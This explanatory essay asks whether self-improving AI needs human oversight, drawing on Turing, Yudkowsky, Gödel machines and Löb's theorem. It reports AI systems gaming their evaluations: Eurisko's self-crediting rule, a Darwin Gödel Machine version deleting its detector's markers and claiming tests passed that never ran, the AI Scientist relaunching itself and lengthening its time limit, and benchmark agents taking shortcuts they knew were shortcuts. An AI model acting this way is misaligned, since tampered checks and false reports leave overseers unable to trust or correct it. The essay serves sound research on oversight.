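# Does a newly built AI need human oversight to improve itself safely?

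## The argument and the terms it uses

A self-improving AI is a computer system that changes its own workings to get better at something. Researchers have discussed the idea since the first years of computing, and by 2026 the companies that build the largest AI models were using those models to help make the next ones. One worry is that self-improvement could cause accidents, meaning harm that neither the makers nor the users intended. A system told to improve itself may interpret the instruction in a way nobody meant, make a change whose effects it cannot check, or damage the parts it needs to detect that something has gone wrong. Some people conclude that a new system should improve itself only under human supervision, with feedback like that a teacher gives a learner.

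### What counts as self-improvement

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, program code or weights. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the network behaves. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better at what its makers intended. A change that raises a test score without improving the intended work is not self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is a series of improvements in which each helps to produce the next, so a single round of tuning doesn't qualify, however large the gain.

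Other people use these words differently. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) offers definitions and sorts self-improving software into types. Companies still disagree about the terms. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (CityNews, 2026), an Associated Press report, some count any feedback from an AI on a model's improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. Two companies could therefore do the same work, and only one would announce it as recursive self-improvement.

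It also matters what the system changes. There are roughly four levels.

- **Memory and instructions.** The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early example. Turing (1950) described a machine that stores instructions, some of them from a teacher and some that the machine works out for itself, such as a rule to drop a method once a quicker one has proved itself. A person can read a change like this and delete it.
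- **Tools and the surrounding program.** Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, searched for ideas by means of heuristics (rules of thumb), and it could modify the heuristics themselves. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, admired the design, though he allowed that the reported results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. The equivalent today is a language model that edits the ordinary program around it, the one that feeds it text and runs its commands.
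- **Weights.** DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its training procedure adjusted the weights in the light of the games. Nobody can read the new numbers and see what the program has learned.
- **The building of a successor.** Here the system leaves itself alone and works on the next one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

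People can in principle reverse a change at any of these levels by rollback, which means restoring an earlier saved version of the system. Rollback does not undo the effects of anything the system did after the change.

In late 2026, AI systems play a large part in their own development, but as far as outsiders can tell they don't run it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) noted that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. They also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though this doesn't cover any systems that laboratories haven't disclosed. They found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI carries out, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or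 how much AI's ideas have contributed to better models. The best-known figure, Anthropic's claim that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research under human supervision, comes from the company itself. Even as assistants, these systems have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warned that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

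### Oversight and feedback are different things

In everyday speech, "supervision" covers both oversight and feedback, but a system can have one without the other. Oversight is people's power to inspect, approve, refuse or reverse what a system does. The overseer is whoever exercises that power in practice. Feedback is information that a system learns from, such as rewards, corrections, demonstrations or test results.

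Oversight and feedback can each exist without the other. For example, a coding assistant might propose edits to its own program and wait for an engineer to accept or reject each one, but keep no record of the verdicts. The engineer oversees the assistant and can refuse any edit, but the assistant gets no feedback, so it will propose the same bad edit tomorrow. Copies of a program that retrain themselves every night on the day's results, on machines that nobody can inspect or switch off, have plenty of feedback but no oversight.

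Turing's scheme included both, though he didn't name them separately. His experimenter rewards and punishes a machine, which is feedback. The experimenter also builds one machine, teaches it, then builds another and judges which is better. The machine judged worse learns nothing from the comparison, and the experimenter stops using it.

The difference between feedback and a veto matters most when a mistake is permanent, because people can prevent it by refusing beforehand but can't fix it with feedback afterwards. So even if new systems have a lot to learn from people, it takes further premises to conclude that people should hold a veto.

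### Where the idea comes from

The comparison with a child goes back to Turing's 1950 paper. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people might program an adult mind directly in fifty years if they threw nothing away. So it seemed quicker to program something like a child's mind, which he hoped would be mostly blank, and then educate it. Hall (2007) later estimated that the education would take less than 1% of the effort of direct programming.

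Turing acknowledged that teaching by reward and punishment has limits. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. People who use the child comparison to argue for supervision tend to overlook this ignorance. It weakens their argument, because a teacher who can't see inside the pupil is in a poor position to inspect changes there.

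The recursive part of the argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good favoured building one, and opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. But he added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

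Yudkowsky considered how such a process might start. He used the term "seed AI" for a system designed to improve itself from a modest beginning. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* defines this as an AI that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", and many people now understand it that way. In his own early texts, the programmers had a much bigger part. In the 2002 paper he distinguished weak self-improvement, in which a constant intelligence works on a growing stock of material (as human brains do with human culture), from strong self-improvement, in which the gains also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would improve itself in the strong sense, but he expected its early development to be "entirely dominated by the human programmers". At first it would contribute no more than an optimizing compiler does, a tool that makes a program run faster without changing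 its design. Later it would improve a few of its own components, and later still it would make the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, only less well.

That forecast was about ability. Yudkowsky made the claim about safety in an earlier and longer work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that young AIs would probably be less trustworthy than humans because they would be new and untried, so the need for safeguards was a plain fact and not human paranoia. In the short term, the AI would rely on its programmers for most of the thinking about its goals. Yudkowsky wanted human supervision, but he didn't want the design to depend on it. He recommended planning on the assumptions that the AI would change its own architecture quickly, with no human input during the changes, and that the first version to get far had to do so without unrecoverable errors.

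### The five premises

The argument for supervising a new system rests on five premises:

1. An instruction to improve leaves out much of what its authors mean.
2. The system cannot establish beforehand that a change is an improvement.
3. Some changes damage the goals, learning or judgement that the system would need to notice the damage.
4. Some mistakes are permanent, so the system cannot learn by trial to avoid them.
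5. An overseer can supply what is missing at a bearable cost.

The conclusion is that people should supervise the early self-improvement of a newly built system. "Newly built" here means that the system has no track record yet of how its own changes turn out. Eurisko was such a system when Lenat first switched it on, and nothing like it had existed before. Yudkowsky thought the danger was real but tiny, and he was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered it.

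The gap between an instruction and its meaning is easiest to see when makers give the system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also by Yudkowsky, describes an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Reward hacking is a milder and more familiar outcome, where a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

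Even with a perfectly clear instruction, it would still be hard to check whether a change is an improvement. The evaluator that decides this may be a test, a score or a judge. The premise is only that the system can't know in advance whether a change will be an improvement. Taken alone, that supports testing, which the system could do without a person by making a change, seeing how it went, and keeping or discarding the result.

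This is not enough, because the change may damage the system's ability to judge the result. The worst case Yudkowsky could think of was a young self-modifying AI making an innocent error that flattens its whole system of goals. The human observers miss the error, and it happens too early for the AI to be able to search its own code for mistakes but late enough for it to hide the problem. The same passage gives a good reason for doubt. Yudkowsky ranked ordinary mistakes among the least frightening failures, because a system whose goals are intact will try to correct them. He also expected a hundred harmless errors before the first one that affected the goals, and dozens of obvious disasters before one that passed unnoticed. He had no data for this intuition, and he advised designers not to rely on it.

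The argument probably depends most on the premise that some mistakes are permanent. A trap is a state that permanently lowers what an agent can achieve once the agent enters it. In a world without traps, a system could recover from any error, including an error in its own judgement if someone had kept a backup, and supervision would only save time. In a world with traps, an agent that discovers one by entering it can't undo the damage, so the warning has to come from elsewhere. Formal work on mentors starts from this problem. A mentor is a trusted party who can choose or show an action when the agent asks or a rule calls for it.

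The first four premises are about what the system lacks, while the fifth is about people. Someone could accept the first four and still deny that anyone else has what the system lacks. The overseer does have an advantage in judging what the instruction means, since the people who gave it usually know what they didn't mean once they see it. The advantage is much less clear in judging whether a given change to a large program or a billion weights is safe, and an engineer who approves a change without understanding it adds little but delay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, pointed out in the Associated Press report that AI works far faster than humans do. As AI does more of the work, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of the total time.

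### Supervision at the start, or always

The conclusion has a weak version, in which people supervise a system closely at the start and relax as evidence about it builds up, and a strong version, in which they never stop supervising it closely.

Yudkowsky's position in 2001 was close to the weak version. He thought that even if an AI became able to improve itself very rapidly, its programmers should ask it to hold back while they caught up with the work on its goals, which he called a "controlled ascent". He thought the delay had to be temporary, because a permanent one was probably impossible to justify in any sensible system of goals. Good's proviso supports the opposite view, since it requires control over a machine that already surpasses everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is also on that side. According to CityNews, he wants advanced AI that stays within limits and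 never becomes an unbounded system with high autonomy.

The weak version needs a rule for when to relax oversight, and self-modification makes that rule hard to write. A system that has rewritten a large part of itself is to some extent newly built again, and how much of its earlier track record still applies depends on what it changed. Nor does greater ability show that oversight can be relaxed. Yudkowsky observed that the point at which rapid self-improvement becomes possible depends on computing power and on skill at rewriting code, and has no connection with how well anyone has worked out the system's goals. Overseers who relaxed as the system grew more capable could be reducing oversight just as the stakes rose.

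The strong version avoids the problem of timing, but it depends on the overseer staying useful indefinitely. Yudkowsky thought an AI would eventually be able to predict everything its programmers would tell it, a point he called the Bayesian Boundary. Their feedback would then carry no new information, and he held that a controlled ascent was possible only up to that point. This seems right about feedback, but it is less clear that oversight would stop being useful, because a refusal the AI predicted still stops a change if the AI can't get around it. Anyone who wants supervision to continue past that point has to argue that people should keep the power to refuse changes, since they would have little left to teach the AI.

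## How an instruction to improve can be misread

The argument's first premise is that an instruction to improve leaves out much of what the people giving it mean. "Improve yourself" could be a request for a higher test score, a wider range of abilities, greater skill at making further improvements, or better service to the people who built the system. Improving one of these usually improves the others, so people can give the instruction for a long time without having to choose between them. But a change can help with one and hurt another.

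In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a coding system that rewrites its own program. A version that practised only on Python problems ended up slightly better at Python, and worse at other languages, than a version that practised on all of them. Which version improved more depends on what its makers wanted it for.

A higher score can also come at the expense of later improvement. In the main run of the same system, two of the changes that led to the best final version at first lowered the score. A rule that kept only score-raising changes would have discarded both. The designers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tried to measure a version's potential for later improvement directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls their measure "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the measure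 rates a version by how its whole line performs.

Serving an AI's makers better can conflict with all the other meanings of "improve". A coding assistant that stopped asking users to confirm risky steps would probably pass more tests in the time allowed, take on more kinds of work and rewrite itself faster, but its makers might well think it had got worse.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the gap in general terms. A user writes a prompt that captures only part of what they intend. It leaves out requirements that seemed too obvious to state and options that the user considered and rejected. A system that works to satisfy the prompt is therefore working on a proxy for the user's intent. The paper cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that any proxy can be hacked, apart from trivial cases and proxies that rank every possible behaviour just as the true aim does. A proxy can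 be hacked if some change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the thing it stands for. A given system may never find such a change.

### Misunderstanding, gaming and bungling

Suppose engineers tell a coding assistant to change itself so that more of its programs pass their tests. They want the programs to work. This can go wrong in three ways, which people often confuse.

The assistant may misunderstand the instruction, take passing the tests to be its whole job, and edit a test that keeps failing. Or it may game the score, editing the test because its training rewarded passing, even though it knows the engineers want working programs. Or it may make a mistake while trying to write better programs, such as introducing a bug that corrupts files when it rewrites its own editing tool.

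Misunderstanding and gaming both count as reward hacking and can produce the same edit, so nobody can tell them apart from the edit alone. A clearer instruction should fix a misunderstanding, but it does little about gaming, where the system already understood what the engineers wanted. Bungling, where the system attempts the intended improvement but does it badly, needs better testing or a more skilful system.

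### Why a rare false gain tends to win

Even rare false gains can cause trouble, because self-improving systems usually try many changes and build on the ones that score best.

Suppose a system proposes 200 edits to itself and keeps the one with the highest score. Each edit has an independent 1% chance of being a false gain, meaning that it raises the score without improving the work. Suppose also that any false gain outscores every real one. The chance that none of the 200 edits is a false gain is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. So the system keeps a false gain about 87% of the time, even though on average only two of the 200 edits are false gains. An engineer who checked ten edits at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no false gains.

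The chance that the winning edit is false, under the same assumptions, is as follows.

| Chance that any one edit is a false gain | 80 edits | 200 edits | 2,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 55% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 18% | 86% |

Making the system ten times less prone to false gains helps a great deal, but the benefit disappears if it also tries ten times as many edits.

The assumption that matters most is that false gains outscore real ones. If they were only about as large as real gains, the winner would be false about 1% of the time and there would be little to worry about. The assumption seems reasonable when the system can reach the evaluator, because a system that can alter its own marking can give itself full marks, and honest work seldom gets full marks. It is less reasonable when the evaluator is out of reach and the exploits are small. (Luck in testing also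 flatters the winner, even if nothing has been hacked, but that is a separate problem.)

### Eurisko

The best-known early case is Lenat's Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program gave each rule a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, that reflected how useful the rule had been. One of the first rules it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see what was so good about it. By watching it closely, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

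The program credited rules whose names appeared beside good discoveries, so H59 scored well by writing its own name there. H59 was a piece of code that could neither misunderstand Lenat's intentions nor set out to game the score. A process that makes variants and favours the ones with high scores is enough to produce reward hacking, even if the system isn't clever or devious.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

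In the other story, Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. Lenat called the experiment that led to it daring but ill-advised. The rule was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem. Lenat put this down to luck. It wasn't self-correction, because Eurisko hadn't detected that the rule was bad.

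Eurisko also made programming mistakes. Lenat had stored its control code in a form it could edit, hoping it would improve the code. By his account, letting Eurisko edit the code "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's poor grasp of programming.

Eurisko is poor evidence of what a system does when people leave it to improve itself, because Lenat regularly corrected it, which may have both helped it succeed and kept it from doing damage. The fullest record of his involvement concerns Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of futuristic ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat had entered 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. The program then spent some 1,300 hours of computing time on simulated battles. After every 12 hours or so of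 running, usually in the morning, Lenat went through the results, deleted rules he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

The winning designs also exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people aboard would be left with 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on board, so the first such hit still left enough people to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes. Lenat didn't mind that his program had found loopholes instead of sound naval principles, since his aim was to win the tournament. Eurisko's search produced both these ships and H59, and only Lenat's aims make the ships a success and H59 a failure.

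All this comes from Lenat's own account. He didn't count how many rules went wrong, so his account shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system has a much better record, because they kept every version of it. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine asks for test results instead of proofs. It begins with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats a loop:

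1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few working offspring, but every version keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score.

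Keeping weaker versions in an archive lets the system return to an idea that looked unpromising at first. In a comparison run without the archive, each version built only on the latest one, and a bad change made later improvements harder. In another comparison, a fixed agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This result gives some support to the assumption behind the whole design, that a version that scores better at coding is also better at improving itself.

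After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the loop itself had used. When Zhang and colleagues used the full test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

Much of the remaining gain looks real. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not been developed on, which was about twice the starting agent's score. When both agents ran on a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that version scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19.0%. The useful changes were mundane, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Implementation also mattered, as two versions meant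 to provide finer-grained editing scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

In a separate run, the language model sometimes wrote out what looked like a command and its output without having run anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the project, adds that the invented logs became part of the text the system worked from, so it later treated its proposed changes as if they had passed their tests.

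Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault in itself. To measure it, they had the program write special markers into the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model had been imitating a tool call. A version could earn 1 point for showing no imitation, and then up to 1 more for really using tools whenever it called the model. The researchers told the system not to change the markers and hid the checking code from it.

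Over 150 rounds, the best honest result was version 96, which filtered out some invented tool calls and scored 1.67. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so there were none to imitate and the check found nothing wrong, but the model could still invent results. As in the worked example, a false gain ranked first and the best real one ranked just below it. People discovered the hack by reading the record of changes, though the score gave them no particular reason to read it.

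It is less clear which kind of failure this was. Sakana AI describes it as sabotage of the detector, in defiance of an explicit instruction. The edit also allows a milder reading, because it replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". An agent that couldn't see the checking code may have thought it was cleaning up the logs. In that case the agent carelessly ignored an instruction, and its edit won because of how the scoring worked. However, Zhang and colleagues found that hacking happened more often when the agent could see the checking code, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

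Zhang and colleagues did not let their system change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. They cited a limited computing budget, whereas Lenat had protected part of Eurisko because its rules were cheating. They also suggested letting the system edit these parts in future. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can now edit their own modification procedure. This leaves less code protected in the way Lenat protected part of Eurisko, though it isn't the same as giving a system access to its own evaluator.

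### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI also built the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that thinks up research ideas in machine learning, programs and runs the experiments, and writes a paper on the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the system added a command to its experiment file that started the system again, and copies piled up until a person stepped in. In another run it saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

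The system did its programming through a tool that shows a language model an error and prompts it for a fix. If the error is that time ran out, removing the time limit is an obvious fix. Many readers took the system's behavior as a machine seizing resources and escaping control, but the programmer Jimmy Koppel, quoted in the blog post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, wasn't impressed.

Koppel's explanation seems right. The system's job was to edit an experiment script, and the published prompts included no instruction to leave the time limit alone. The relaunching may have a similarly mundane cause, since the prompt said that a certain command would run after each change, and the system could have interpreted this as something it had to arrange. The checkpoints were simply a mistake. So the AI Scientist is weak evidence that AI systems want resources. It is better evidence for the first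 premise, because its makers had a limit in mind and the system had no way to distinguish limits from code it was allowed to change. The makers conceded that they had done little to isolate the system from the rest of the computer, and a person still had to step in to stop the copies.

### Would a more capable system know what was meant?

One objection is that these systems were simply not very capable. Eurisko had no information about what people usually want, and the AI Scientist used language models from 2024. A more capable system would understand that someone who asks for working programs doesn't want the tests edited, so the first premise should become less true as AI improves.

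The objection is probably right about misunderstanding, and it has some force against bungling too, since Lenat blamed Eurisko's failures on poor programming. It doesn't follow that gaming will decline. To game a score knowingly, a system has to understand what the score is for and be skilled enough to find an exploit. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argued from 26 machine learning anecdotes that large modern models have not removed the old failures and can make them worse. But people remember anecdotes because they are surprising, so a collection of them can't show how common the behaviour is. Two members of the team had also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

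*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how AI evaluations fail, reports a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a test of reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the test in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning (rewards for successful attempts), did so in 13.9%. The comparison suggests that training a model to succeed at tasks can make it more likely to exploit them, regardless of what it understands. It covers only one family of models and one test, and the review warns against pooling such rates or reading them as a general effect of scale. The review also mentions cases that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in leading systems. These included tampering with the timer that measured performance, and exploitation of test cases by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

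None of this shows that the models recognised what they were doing. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to showing that. Its machine-learning tasks contain optional shortcuts that raise the score without solving the task properly. In one matched comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a shortcut in 50.9% of runs and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1%. Running the same models inside different agent software made no clear difference. Both models have since had successors, so the exact rates are already dated.

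The benchmark's creators also examined what the agents wrote in 681 runs that two automated judges agreed were reward hacking. In 404 of these runs (59.3%), the agent either identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291 of those 404 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In the other 113, it expressed doubts about its method but submitted the result anyway.

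*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in games where cheating is easy to detect. Some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning, dismissed the legitimate moves and then cheated. A model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, which the paper treats as a sign of intent. Repetition is weaker evidence of intent than the written reasoning, because language models tend to continue patterns already in their context.

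So capable models sometimes take a shortcut they recognise, and a system that understands its task may still not do what its makers meant. The evidence doesn't settle whether recognising a shortcut holds models back at all, because the 681 runs include only agents that took it and so can't show how often agents notice it and decline. An agent may also spot a shortcut without knowing that its makers would object. If it openly presents the shortcut as a success, it may believe that it has done well, particularly if the task asked for the highest score. A clearer instruction might still help such agents, but it is unlikely to help much with those that had already questioned their own method.

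Even a system that always meant well could still produce false gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects changes by their scores, regardless of motive, so an honest mistake that earns an undeserved high score does as well as a deliberate hack. Good intentions make false gains rarer, which is valuable by the earlier arithmetic, but a long enough search will still find one.

In the 291 runs where the agent was open about its shortcut, an overseer would have learned of it by reading the agent's own account. At the other extreme, in 52 of the 681 runs the agent left no sign of awareness or no usable text at all, so an overseer would have had to examine the work itself to find the false gain.

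## Why a system cannot fully check its own changes

To avoid keeping false gains, a system has to check each change before relying on it. The argument's second premise is that a new system can't do this. It could try to prove beforehand that a change will help, or it could make the change and measure what happens. A proof would settle the matter, but proofs about interesting changes are very hard to find. Trials are easier, but each leaves some chance of error, and the errors add up as the system makes more changes.

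### Proof before every change

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked out the first approach in full. His Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms, the statements that its proofs take for granted. These describe its hardware, its own starting code, the costs of its actions, the rewards it should collect and whatever its designers know about the environment.
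2. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove things about them.
3. The searcher looks for one kind of theorem in particular, that switching to the new program now has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the old one.
4. If it finds such a proof in time, the machine hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

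The utility is normally the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine has to prove that u(switch at t) > u(don't switch at t), where u is this utility and t is the moment of the switch.

Schmidhuber showed that any rewrite that passes this test is "globally optimal", meaning that switching to it now is better than waiting for a later one. This holds because the value of not switching already includes whatever the machine might gain if its proof searcher kept running and found a better rewrite. The new program may still not be the best one possible, and the machine may never find a rewrite that it can prove useful.

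The theorem assumes that the makers can write the utility down formally and that the axioms don't contradict each other. But consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If the makers forgot to list a downside, the machine could validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Even perfect proofs wouldn't correct for something the makers meant but left out of the instructions.

### Why useful proofs are rare

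Some changes are easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one exactly. In another of his examples, the environment rewards the machine for pressing a lever, but the machine's initial problem solver has a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever.

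In both examples the axioms cover everything relevant. But if a language model changes its weights to try to give better medical advice, a proof that the change is an improvement would need axioms about what patients will ask, what they will do with the answers and what makes an answer good. Nobody has such axioms. A Gödel machine can reason about probabilities, so uncertainty alone isn't the obstacle. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) noted in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty for a complex learning system is obtaining the right model and the proof.

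The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among small programs that generate proofs, giving shorter programs larger shares. Suppose the program that would find the proof is 20 instructions long, and each instruction is one of 10 possibilities. It gets about one part in 10^20 of the time, so a proof it could produce in one second would take roughly three trillion years to appear. A rewrite could make the searcher faster, but the machine would first have to find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

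Finally, some useful rewrites have no proof. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it includes enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore any improvement it couldn't prove, but he thought this shouldn't worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That is a fair point against human oversight, since an overseer can't supply a proof that doesn't exist. But people often adopt unproven changes based on evidence, and a machine that never did so would miss most of the improvements available to it.

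### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proof is also difficult when a system tries to replace itself with a better reasoner. The present system can't predict all of its successor's decisions, because it would have to do the same thinking itself. So it needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem, which they called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

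In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, let φ be any statement, and let □φ mean that T can prove φ. To trust its own proofs about φ, T would have to prove □φ → φ, or "if T can prove φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem is:

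If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, if T can prove that φ would be true if T proved it, then T can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can show its own proofs of a statement to be reliable only when it can already prove that statement. For example, a system that could show its own proofs of 0 = 1 to be reliable would also prove that 0 = 1.

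The proof takes four steps.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The sentence refers to its own provability.
2. Suppose that T can prove ψ. Then it can prove □ψ → φ. It can also prove □ψ, since it can verify its own proofs, and the two together give φ. T can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Now assume that T trusts itself about φ, so that it proves □φ → φ. With the result of step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
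4. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ. It can verify this proof, which gives □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. The agent can prove that any action the successor takes will have a safety proof in T. To conclude that the action will be safe, it must also prove in T that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe, so the agent has to redo the work it wanted to hand over. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, presents the obstacle in this form.

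A Gödel machine runs into the same difficulty if it justifies a change to its proof searcher in the obvious way, on the grounds that whatever the new searcher proves will be true. Rewrites that don't rely on the truth of future proofs, such as swapping in a faster routine that provably gives the same outputs, can avoid this difficulty.

### Partial remedies

The known remedies all have drawbacks. For example, a strong formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent can trust a successor that assumes a little less than it does. But each generation would then reason in a weaker system than the last, which is a poor basis for recursive self-improvement.

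Another remedy is to limit the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting the parts of its code that it may rewrite. It also offers a way to reason about which statements an agent may assert rather than which are true. The lecture notes mention bounding the length of proofs, which avoids the self-reference but fails when the reasoning needs many steps. Limiting a reasoner's memory and speed doesn't by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem still holds.

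Logicians can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and constructs two that remain consistent.

Reasoning with probabilities may be the most promising remedy. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that reasons this way, though he didn't show that such an agent would trust its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport studied this question in *Understanding Trust* (2025) for agents that maximise expected utility. They first proved that an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation has no reason to prefer modifying itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. But they found this result unsatisfying because such an agent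 never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

Their second result is about an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, and it needs a stronger assumption. Suppose someone offers the agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice and offers them again. The agent knows it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would have done better by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues had to rule out such failures with an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable", and they describe their results as sketches. The theorems are also about an agent that would not choose to change itself, so they offer little help in judging whether a given change is an improvement.

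Critics have objected that people predict and trust their own future decisions without proving anything, so the obstacle may be peculiar to formal logic. This seems largely right for practical systems. Researchers who worked on the obstacle didn't expect real systems to run entirely on formal proofs either, and used proof because it was the best formal model of abstract reasoning they had. But without proof, confidence has to come from evidence, and a system that plans thousands of changes needs far more confidence in each one than a person who makes a few.

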